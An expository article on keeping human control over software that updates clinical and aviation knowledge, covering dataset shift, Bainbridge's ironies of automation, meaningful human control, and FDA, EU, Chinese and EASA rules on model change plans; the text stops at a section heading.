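# Human control over automated updating of knowledge and procedures

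## What changes when a machine updates the knowledge people work by

Doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers work from knowledge that other people wrote down, such as tables of maximum doses, navigation data, checklists, and formulas that estimate a patient's risk from age and blood pressure. Committees and editors used to revise this material by hand. Software now does part of this work and can import new tables, redraft procedures and refit a prediction model to data from last month's patients, with or without a person's approval.

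A knowledge update is a change to the data, rules, model or procedures that a system uses to produce its later outputs. The system's operators, the people who work with it and answer for the results, need to be able to tell it what they know, judge what it has changed, and get wrong changes corrected. Automated updating can weaken these abilities even when most updates are improvements, for reasons that research on industrial automation described in the 1980s.

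### Joint systems and where their knowledge sits

In 1983 the human-factors researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating a person and a machine that work on the same problem as one system. The measure of success for this joint human-machine system is their combined performance. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, showed why this matters with the example of an imagined computer consultant. Its builders aim for a machine that is usually right. The user gives it data, receives a solution, and accepts or rejects it. The machine looks good on its own, but the pair may do no better than the machine, or even worse, because the user has no help telling its good solutions from its bad ones.

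The joint system can be larger than one person at one screen. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of Hollnagel and Woods's books, notes that they later counted whole organisations. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), includes the designer as well as the controller and the technology. For a hospital, then, the joint system includes the supplier's engineers and the pharmacy committee. An update that makes the software more accurate can still make this larger system worse if the doctors no longer know when to rely on the software.

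The knowledge in such a system can sit in four places, and the place largely decides what a person can do about an error.

| Place | Examples | What a person can read | What a correction involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables | Maximum doses, waypoint coordinates | Every entry | Changing the entry and all its copies |
| Written rules and procedures | An alert rule, a cockpit checklist | The text, though not always how rules interact | Rewriting the rule and teaching it to people who learnt the old one |
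| Model weights (the numbers a model learns from data) | A sepsis alarm, a surgical risk score | Each coefficient in a small formula; very little in a large neural network | Refitting or retraining, which can shift other outputs too |
| Documents or memory that a model consults | Guidelines that a language model searches, notes that an AI agent saves from earlier tasks | The text, though not always its influence on an answer | Editing the text, then confirming that the answers change |

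Nobody can change one fact in a neural network's weights the way a pharmacist changes one dose. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites research in which presenting the same training data in a different order produced a substantially different model. The same dose limit may also appear in a table, in a ward protocol, in a guideline that a language model searches, and, indirectly, in weights fitted to years of past prescriptions. Correcting the table does not change the other three.

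### Why the knowledge has to change, and how

Leaving everything alone is not a safe alternative, because the world moves. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data behind a model and the data it now meets. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give a stark case. The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model that raised an alert when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 changed who was in the beds and what a fever meant, spurious alerts multiplied, and in April 2020 the hospital's AI committee switched the model off. Michigan was not alone. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in sepsis alerts across four health systems, at a time when cancelled operations had reduced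 patient numbers. (More alerts need not all be false ones, since the patients who still came in may have been sicker.)

Most causes are more ordinary than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list a change of diagnostic coding system, a more sensitive blood test, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a payment rule that rewards doctors for recording sepsis. New treatments are another cause. Once statins came into wide use, older models of cardiovascular risk no longer fitted the patients. Using a model in a different place can have a similar effect to using it at a later time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on external data.

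Slow revision can also leave people relying on outdated models. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating the risks of heart surgery. Surgical results improved quickly, but the formula's successor did not arrive until 2012, some 13 years after the original. Even a new model can be out of date. If an illness grows steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model that ignores time will fit the middle of that period, not the present.

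Hatherley distinguishes three ways of keeping up:

- In conventional updating, users or an occasional audit turn up a problem, someone gathers data, and the developer releases a new version.
- In dynamic updating, monitoring runs all the time, but the changes still come as separate releases.
- In continuous updating, data from daily use flow back into the model and keep changing it, to improve it as well as to maintain it.

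Researchers use these names inconsistently. Jenkins and colleagues, whom Hatherley cites for the distinction, describe five arrangements rather than three. Their "dynamic model" adapts as data on new patients arrive, which is closer to Hatherley's continuous updating. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) applies "dynamic" to any repeated updating with new data. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the label "dynamic" whether a product will change between releases.

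The difference that matters most to an operator is whether the system stays locked between releases. Under conventional or dynamic updating, the same input gives the same output until someone issues a new version, so operators have a fixed version to test and a known date on which it changed. Under continuous updating they have neither, and two patients with identical characteristics can receive different risk estimates on different days. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if the model changes with every patient, each version can be validated only on the next patient. They conclude that the process that produces the versions has to be validated instead, but they admit that methods for doing so are lacking, which is one reason such models were still rare in healthcare when they wrote. Hatherley adds that copies of one system become different when they learn from local data at two hospitals.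 A doctor who works at both then uses two different systems with the same name, and may be unable to say why they disagree (an instance of what Hatherley calls update opacity).

### Overriding an output and correcting its source

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns doctors whenever a dose exceeds a stored maximum. An automatic update has applied a drug's maximum for one illness to every use of the drug. A doctor treating a different illness, for which a higher dose is standard, recognises the warning as wrong and dismisses it, so the patient gets the right dose.

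The doctor has overridden one warning, but the stored maximum is unchanged. It will produce the same warning for every other patient in the same position, including the patient of a trainee on a night shift who believes the warning and lowers the dose. Overriding also works only when the error is visible. If the update had stored a maximum that was too high, no warning would have appeared.

Many systems give users no control beyond the override. Woods saw this as a split between responsibility and authority, because the user answers for the outcome but can in practice only accept or reject the machine's solution. Some users then reject everything, while others accept everything because the penalty for a mistaken override is too high. Woods also quotes designers who wanted to make doctors more willing to accept the machine's solutions and suggested letting them enter facts they considered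 important "even if they are not used internally". The box in which a doctor types a reason for dismissing a dose warning may be no better if the software files the reason and nobody who maintains the table reads it.

People need three abilities to control the stored knowledge that later outputs come from. The first is to *inform*, or put knowledge into the system, which requires a channel that reaches the stored knowledge or a person who maintains it. Finlayson and colleagues ask hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians who report a concern what came of it. The second is to *check*, or judge a change, which requires time to look and evidence of what changed, why it changed, and how the new version handles familiar cases. The third is to *correct*, or get a wrong change fixed, which requires authority and a working mechanism.

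For most operators, correcting a faulty update means being able to start a repair that someone with wider authority completes, as the committee did at Michigan. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion must be able to modify it, and that the modified result must take effect. That is right for a single diagnosis, but it would be reckless as a rule for the dose table, where one doctor's mistaken edit would reach as many patients as the faulty update did. Because most operators can't complete a repair themselves, an organisation can fairly demand less of them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.

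*Regulating AI Agents (2026)* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version) might not be effective for AI agents, which may already have taken irreversible actions. Similarly, restoring an earlier dose table does not help patients who have already received doses based on a faulty update.

### Bainbridge's ironies, from control to updating

Checking is the most fragile of these abilities because it depends on what the checker knows. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how automation erodes that knowledge.

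The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support. In practice, the operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Woods quotes an example from circuit design in which a program lays out a whole circuit except for five wires. The engineer has no idea why the program put anything where it did and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

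Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

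People also recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel.

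An operator who only watches an automated system will struggle to stay attentive. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Written logs do not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The computer is used because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only ask whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to approve them.

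Bainbridge was writing about the control of a process, but most of her argument also applies to revising the knowledge behind it. People who stop revising knowledge eventually lose the means of judging revisions. A pharmacist who has kept a hospital's dose tables for years has read the trials, argued with colleagues over whether a limit suits elderly patients, and heard afterwards which limits caused trouble. That work produces the tables, and through it the pharmacist also learns why each number was chosen, which entries are shaky and what changed last month. If software takes over the revising and the pharmacist only approves the results, the pharmacist uses the reasons less and finds them harder to recall. A successor who has only ever approved revisions never learned them.

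Some features of updating make this less of a problem. A reviewer often has days to make a decision that a plant operator would have to make in seconds, and Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Doctors also still treat patients, so they see some of the tables' effects. But they learn from this that a dose usually works, not why the limit is set where it is, and one doctor may never see a rare harm.

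The advantage in time can also disappear if the machine proposes changes faster than anyone can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes how people who review AI agents' output over-trust it, stop keeping an independent understanding of the task, approve by reflex, and may finally lose the knowledge that oversight needs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* summarizes Bainbridge's irony as "Oversight degrades the overseer", and *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* calls for deliberate investment in training to counter it. Extending this claim to the updating of knowledge is still an inference from control tasks, but a plausible one, because people need to use knowledge to form it and keep it, whatever the task.

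People still need to judge a machine's revisions, even if it revises well. Hatherley discusses a philosophical form of the opposing view, computational reliabilism, which holds that a user may justifiably believe the output of a demonstrably reliable system without understanding it. On this view, a doctor should rely on whichever is more reliable, the system or their own judgment. Hatherley objects that in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which is more reliable, and that the answer can change with the group of patients chosen for the comparison. Updating strengthens this objection. A record of reliability applies to the version that was tested, and the newest version is not automatically the best, since adding training data can sometimes lower accuracy. Automated tests can do much of the comparing, but somebody still has to choose the test cases and decide which losses are tolerable,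 which requires knowledge that the pharmacist's successor lacks.

Bainbridge's own remedy for the monitoring problem limits how the computer can work. If people must check the details of its decisions, it has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, and decide at a speed they can keep up with, even when a faster or cleverer method exists. For updates, this means making fewer changes at a time, giving reasons that a reviewer can trace, and accepting some delay before an improvement reaches patients.

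### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed on the words without a detailed theory of what they required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew such a theory from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

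*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the way a thermometer's mercury moves with the temperature but not the humidity. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person accountable for them.

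Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but someone then noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background. The test is how the system would respond if the facts were different, and an unnoticed update can change that response while leaving almost every output the same. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine updates to a hospital's record software can alter the internal definitions of the variables that a model uses. For example, the dose software might lower its maximum for patients with failing kidneys but, after such an update, read kidney function from a field that no longer refreshes. Most patients have healthy kidneys, so most warnings would look the same as before. But if a patient's kidneys failed, the maximum would not change. Aviation has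 a similar problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count inaccurate waypoint data among the causes of airplane crashes.

An update can also change whose reasons the system follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the relevant reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's, not only the operator's. If a supplier raises the threshold for warnings because customers complained that there were too many, the software still responds to human reasons, but perhaps not the ones the hospital would have chosen. The two philosophers acknowledge that tracking alone does not settle such a disagreement between supplier and hospital.

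Tracing also fails when a system changes after a person has come to understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a pilot who must rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to find out beforehand whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and a pilot who skips this check is answerable for what follows. If the pilot did check and the fault lay with others, responsibility traces back to them. But if an unannounced update arrives after the check, the pilot has inspected a version that is no longer in use. The supplier's engineers understand the change but assume that pilots will judge when to rely on the system, and the pilots accept that responsibility with the old version in mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that nobody then satisfies the condition,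 because the people who understand the system are not the ones who feel responsible for its use. They also place a duty on designers not to make the operator's check impossible or unduly difficult, which a silent update does.

The two conditions conflict. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, observe that a system has to adapt to new circumstances to keep tracking people's reasons, but that people will probably lose their moral understanding of a system that adapts by itself. The sepsis model at Michigan failed the first condition because it did not adapt when its patients changed. If it had retrained itself without notice that April, it might have failed the second.

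Jonker and colleagues propose that people and the machine work through each change together and log it with the reasoning behind it, and that a person give the final agreement. This suits a system that changes in separate releases. When a system updates continuously, there is no single change to agree to, so a person can approve only the terms for further changes: which data may enter, how far the outputs may move, and what stops the process.

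## Deciding which updates the machine may make alone

When a hospital lets software revise the knowledge its staff work by, someone has to decide which updates the software may make without approval. The same prescribing software might be allowed to correct a misspelt drug name by itself, while a pharmacist still decides every change to a maximum dose. It therefore makes more sense to grant authority for each kind of update than for a whole system.

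### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Example in the prescribing software | What speaks for it | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write every change | A pharmacist reads a new trial and rewrites the dose limit | A wrong change could do lasting harm, and changes are few | Revision falls behind the evidence |
| The machine proposes, a person approves | The software drafts the new limit and the pharmacist accepts or rejects it | Checking a draft takes less work than writing one, and drafts arrive slowly enough to read | Reviewers start to approve by reflex |
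| The machine makes changes within set limits | The software adjusts an alert threshold each week, by a small maximum amount, if the new setting passes a test | Changes are frequent, the test catches most bad ones, and the rest do little damage | The limits cover only what their authors foresaw |
| The machine makes changes freely | The software reorders the drug menu by frequency of use | Errors are cheap, obvious and easy to undo | Few tasks are as harmless as they look (a doctor may click by habit where another drug used to be) |

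The first things to consider in deciding whether a machine may make an update alone are how much harm a wrong change could do and whether that harm could be reversed. If a wrong change could injure patients before anyone notices, a good average record is not enough to justify letting the machine act alone. Being able to restore the old file is not enough either, because the harm itself has to be reversible.

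The need for speed, however, is a reason to let the machine make some updates alone. If the right threshold for an alarm shifts from week to week, a committee that meets every three months will usually be enforcing an outdated one.

Whether a person's approval is worth having depends on how easily that person can check the update. A pharmacist can compare a proposed dose limit with the trial it came from. Nobody can check a new set of model weights that way, so the reviewer looks at test results instead. A reviewer who accepts every version that passes adds nothing to the tests, so human approval is useful here only if the reviewer can order further tests and sometimes refuses.

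The direction of a change also matters. A hospital might let the software lower maximum doses by itself but leave raising them to the pharmacist, because a maximum that is too high can let an overdose through without a warning. This is a reasonable default, but a maximum that is too low can also lead a junior doctor to undertreat a serious infection.

Some situations fit none of the four arrangements. When Covid-19 disrupted Michigan's sepsis alarm, there was little data for checking a revised version, so switching the alarm off was safer. When an organisation records who may change a system, it should also record who may switch it off.

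One procedure can combine several arrangements. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software that retrains a model on each new batch of data and sorts the result into one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians, or reject. A separate alarm signals whether the version in use is at risk. They tested the software on a sepsis model, using thresholds they describe as illustrative. The original version caught 72.3% of sepsis cases in the test set. A later candidate caught 70.2%, a larger drop than the rules allowed, so the software sent it to clinicians. After the researchers fed in a large batch of corrupted data, a candidate caught only 42.8%, and the software rejected it.

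However, the software approved the next candidate even though it caught slightly fewer cases, 69.7% compared with 70.2%. A clinician who had just reviewed the earlier version would want to know why. Someone has to write such rules and also keep reviewing the decisions they produce.

### The American change control plan

The United States has the most detailed legal version of the third arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices there, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must normally apply to the FDA again. Under a law of December 2022, the manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, listing future changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make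 those changes without applying again.

The recommended contents of a plan appear in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and no manufacturer has to have a plan. It covers changes that people carry out and also changes that software carries out automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". (The FDA's term is broader than continuous updating. Software can install a new version automatically and still keep it locked until the next one.)

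A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the changes one by one. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials recommended a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can verify. For each change the manufacturer states whether people or software will make it, and whether it will affect every copy of the device or only local ones. If software will make it, officials suggested clear boundaries on how far it can go. They named three kinds of change as generally suitable:

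- better measured performance, for example after retraining on new data from the same population and the same type of signal
- new inputs, such as another source of the same type of signal
- use in a particular subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA already authorised the device, once the manufacturer has enough data on them

The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria in advance, so that the manufacturer cannot lower them to pass a disappointing new version. The manufacturer must not train on the test data, which should generally come from different sites. Officials also recommended a table that matches every planned change to the methods that apply to it.

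The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the device as it was before any modification. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of its predecessor, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points while passing every test. By law, another company that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must also compare its product with the version that existed before any planned changes.

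FDA officials illustrated the arrangement with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination, with the help of an imaging drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves alone) stay above a set level. If the manufacturer retrains the model and processing becomes 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original, it can release the new version and just document the change. If it later wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, it must make a new submission, because the plan does not mention this change and it could significantly affect safety.

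Even a change listed in the plan can lose its exemption if the manufacturer departs from the protocol or the new version fails to meet its criteria. The ordinary rules then apply, and officials expect that a submission will usually be required. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission as well. A plan also cannot authorize changes that would give the device a different intended use.

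Doctors and hospitals take no part in this process. The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose the plan and describe changes as the manufacturer makes them, and the law allows the FDA to require notice if the device does not function as intended under the plan. But doctors can judge a particular change only after the manufacturer has made it, under terms that the regulator accepted, perhaps years earlier.

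### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

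The public record included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. It included all four elements for 72%. When an element is missing from the record, a hospital considering the device may be unable to find out how the manufacturer will test an update or whether anyone will announce it, although the plan the FDA authorised may still have contained that element.

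Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions for use, 33% on notices in the software's interface, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Of these devices, 55% used two or more methods. The most common method is easy to miss, because people see revised instructions only if they open them.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Uptake may be low partly because the system is new. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. It also found no mention in the public summaries of continuous performance monitoring or of a level of drift at which the manufacturer would retrain the model.

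Plans have also not led to many devices that learn by themselves. In November 2024 an FDA official told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Two years later Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed devices as generally locked. So far, plans have mostly helped manufacturers release new locked versions sooner. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such case, the lung-disease software Fibresolve.

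### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar exception for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Under Article 43(4), a provider that substantially modifies such a system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

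Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. For example, when doctors respond to a sepsis alarm by treating patients early, some of those patients never develop sepsis. If the model then learns from the outcomes, it will count these successful alarms as false and may stop raising similar ones.

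Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, disregard or override its outputs, and stop it. The article does not give a doctor any say in whether an update goes ahead.

It is still unclear how Article 43(4) will work in practice. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes. Until standards specify this, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters the clinically relevant performance recorded in the device's documentation. They also describe a triage product built on another company's general-purpose model. When that company retrains its model, the product starts to rank patients differently, although neither its provider nor the hospital has done anything. The provider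 cannot keep such a product within agreed limits unless its contract with the supplier covers changes to the model.

In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, explain that the Commission may also limit these duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Under current device law, an update can count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment. Because of the cost, manufacturers often sell static models.

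In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would add predetermined change control plans to device law. Freyer and colleagues expect that the reform, if adopted, will be adopted in 2027 or 2028. They welcome the plans but object that a manufacturer can include only changes it can anticipate when it applies. The reform also leaves out AI agents that consult databases such as PubMed, an index of medical research. A newly indexed paper can change such an agent's advice even though nobody has modified the agent.

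China's medical products regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use and treats retraining as a software change, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). If the manufacturer alters the algorithm, the change normally counts as major and needs a new review. If it only adds training data, the change is major when performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle the update through its own quality system.

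This rule is based on an update's effect, so the manufacturer doesn't have to foresee the update, as it would under a plan. But statistical significance depends on the number of test cases. Suppose a model found 90 of 100 cancers in a test set and the retrained version finds 85. With so few cases, the difference would not reach the usual 5% significance level. With 20,000 cancers, a drop from 90% to 89% would reach it. The rule could therefore let through a serious decline that a small test failed to establish, while sending a trivial one to the regulator. It also sends significant improvements for review, which gives manufacturers a reason to put off useful retraining. A minimum test size and a limit on the acceptable loss would deal with the problem of test size, but significant improvements would still need review.

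### Why aviation excludes learning in service

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a framework for AI in aviation that would prevent adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems, as it explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Developers would retrain models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Monitoring in service would continue, but only to detect problems.

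EASA presents this exclusion as a way to keep innovation within manageable boundaries. It also follows from the evidence the framework requires. An applicant has to define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the trained model. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, adds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. If a model kept learning in flight, the evidence would apply to an earlier model, and the new data would not have passed the same checks. Two aircraft of the same type could also begin to behave differently, and after an accident investigators would have to work out which version of the model had been running.

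EASA also grades AI systems from Level 0, which processes information without any link to a decision, to Level 3, which can operate with little or no human intervention during operation. These levels describe authority over operations, not over updates. A Level 3 system can run on a locked model, while a Level 1 system that only advises the pilot could, in principle, revise itself every night. The pilot might find that Level 1 system harder to supervise than a more autonomous system that stays the same.

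None of this is binding yet. EASA plans a second NPA to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules, but its paper for the September 2026 conference did not list that notice among recent publications and still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which extends its technical guidance to Level 3 systems and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August. The agency excludes learning in service "at this stage", so later rules may relax the exclusion.

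### The case against locking

Locking a model protects people from unchecked changes, but a locked model can become less accurate as the world changes, as EuroSCORE did, and this harms patients. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU's emphasis on approval before release slows adaptation and makes outdated models more likely to stay in clinical use. They cite models that predict acute kidney injury, whose calibration drifted over time. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% develop the condition. If care improves and the true figure falls to 10%, a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more will give many patients a treatment they do not need.

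The harm from locking a model is easy to overlook because the model gets worse gradually, whereas a bad update has a date, a version number and a person who released it. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because such decline is not a reportable event. A regulator that relied on reported incidents would therefore see the harm from bad updates more clearly than the harm from missing ones, and would judge locking safer than it is.

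Much of this criticism, however, applies to slow releases rather than to locking. The Chinese rules and EASA's proposal both allow retraining, and a model stays locked only until its next release. A manufacturer that can notice drift, retrain, test and release within a month or two limits patients' exposure to an outdated model and still gives doctors a fixed version to learn. Continuous updating has a clear advantage only if conditions change faster than that and outcomes are known quickly. When a model predicts death within a year, it takes until next year to find out whether this month's predictions were right.

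A pre-approved plan shortens the wait between releases, which answers much of the case against locking. A manufacturer can foresee a kind of change without knowing when it will come, which weakens the objection that plans cover only foreseen changes. Many ordinary causes of dataset shift are familiar. A plan could provide for a more sensitive blood test as a new input. It could also allow the manufacturer to retrain on new data when a merger brings in rural patients who already fall within the device's authorised population, or when a new treatment lowers everyone's risk.

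Covid-19 is a harder case. A plan might well have allowed the supplier of Michigan's sepsis model to retrain it on the patients of spring 2020, since the inputs and the intended use had not changed. The acceptance criteria would have been the obstacle. A test set collected before the pandemic would have favoured a model suited to the earlier patients, and the version that worked best on the new ones could have failed. The supplier would have needed a different test, and so probably a new submission. A plan that lists the right change can therefore still fail in an emergency, because its test was chosen for earlier conditions.

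Plans also permit updates without requiring them. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can still let its model become outdated, and if the public summary states no trigger for retraining, a hospital cannot tell when to expect a new version. In Europe, liability law may put some pressure on manufacturers to update, because the revised Product Liability Directive expands their duties to do so, according to Lee and colleagues. Dabek and colleagues counted 794 American devices, of which 751 had no plan. Even with a plan, somebody has to collect current data and watch for drift, and Lee and colleagues expect this to work best in well-resourced hospitals.

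Much wider limits would not solve the problem. A plan that allowed any retraining on any data would cover almost every surprise, but no test written in advance could check everything the plan allowed. Lee and colleagues suggest instead grading software changes, from recalibration alone, through retraining within a fixed architecture, to a new architecture, and setting separate rules for each grade.

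Recalibration is a good candidate for a machine to do alone. In its simplest form, it rescales the predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked, so a checker mainly has to confirm that the new predictions match recent outcomes. The size of the adjustment still needs a limit. If the software suddenly has to halve every risk to match the latest data, it should stop and alert a person, because care may have improved or a laboratory feed may have broken, and recalibration would hide either one.

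## Testing an update against the version people know

Retraining is harder to check than recalibration because it can change which patients a model gets right. Many acceptance tests do not measure this change. They compare averages, so the new version passes if it gets more cases right than the old one. But operators have learnt from experience where they can trust the old version, and a new version that is better overall may fail in those places.

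### How a more accurate model can make the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which discharged patients will be readmitted to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps accepting its advice about them, and some get the wrong care.

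The doctor has a mental model of the system, which is a working picture of what it does and where it fails. To see what happens when an update makes a mental model inaccurate, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game of 150 rounds. In each round, the player decided whether an object was defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The player could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

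At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time. At that rate, a player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), while a player who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts only the correct 80% and averages 3.2 cents a round.

At round 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update added no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

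The payoffs explain why the more accurate Marvin could do so much damage. A player who relearns perfectly earns 3.4 cents a round, only 0.2 cents more than before. A player who does not relearn loses 20 cents on every new error in a place they trust, since they miss the 4 cents and pay the 16. New errors in just 1% of rounds therefore cost as much as a perfectly informed player gains. If all of Marvin's remaining errors fell where the player trusted it, the player's average would drop from 3.2 cents to 0.2. Someone who had learnt nothing and accepted everything would now earn 1 cent. (These averages are calculations from the payoffs, not measured results.)

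A doctor has an advantage over these players because they can examine the patient and may catch some of the new errors, but relearning may be slow. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, the stated figure did not change. The study was not about updates, and some people may have changed their minds slightly but rounded the number. Still, it suggests that one surprising error often won't change how someone relies on a system.

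Asking users what they think of a new version is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people's trust and satisfaction could change while their tendency to follow its recommendations stayed the same.

### Counting what an update breaks

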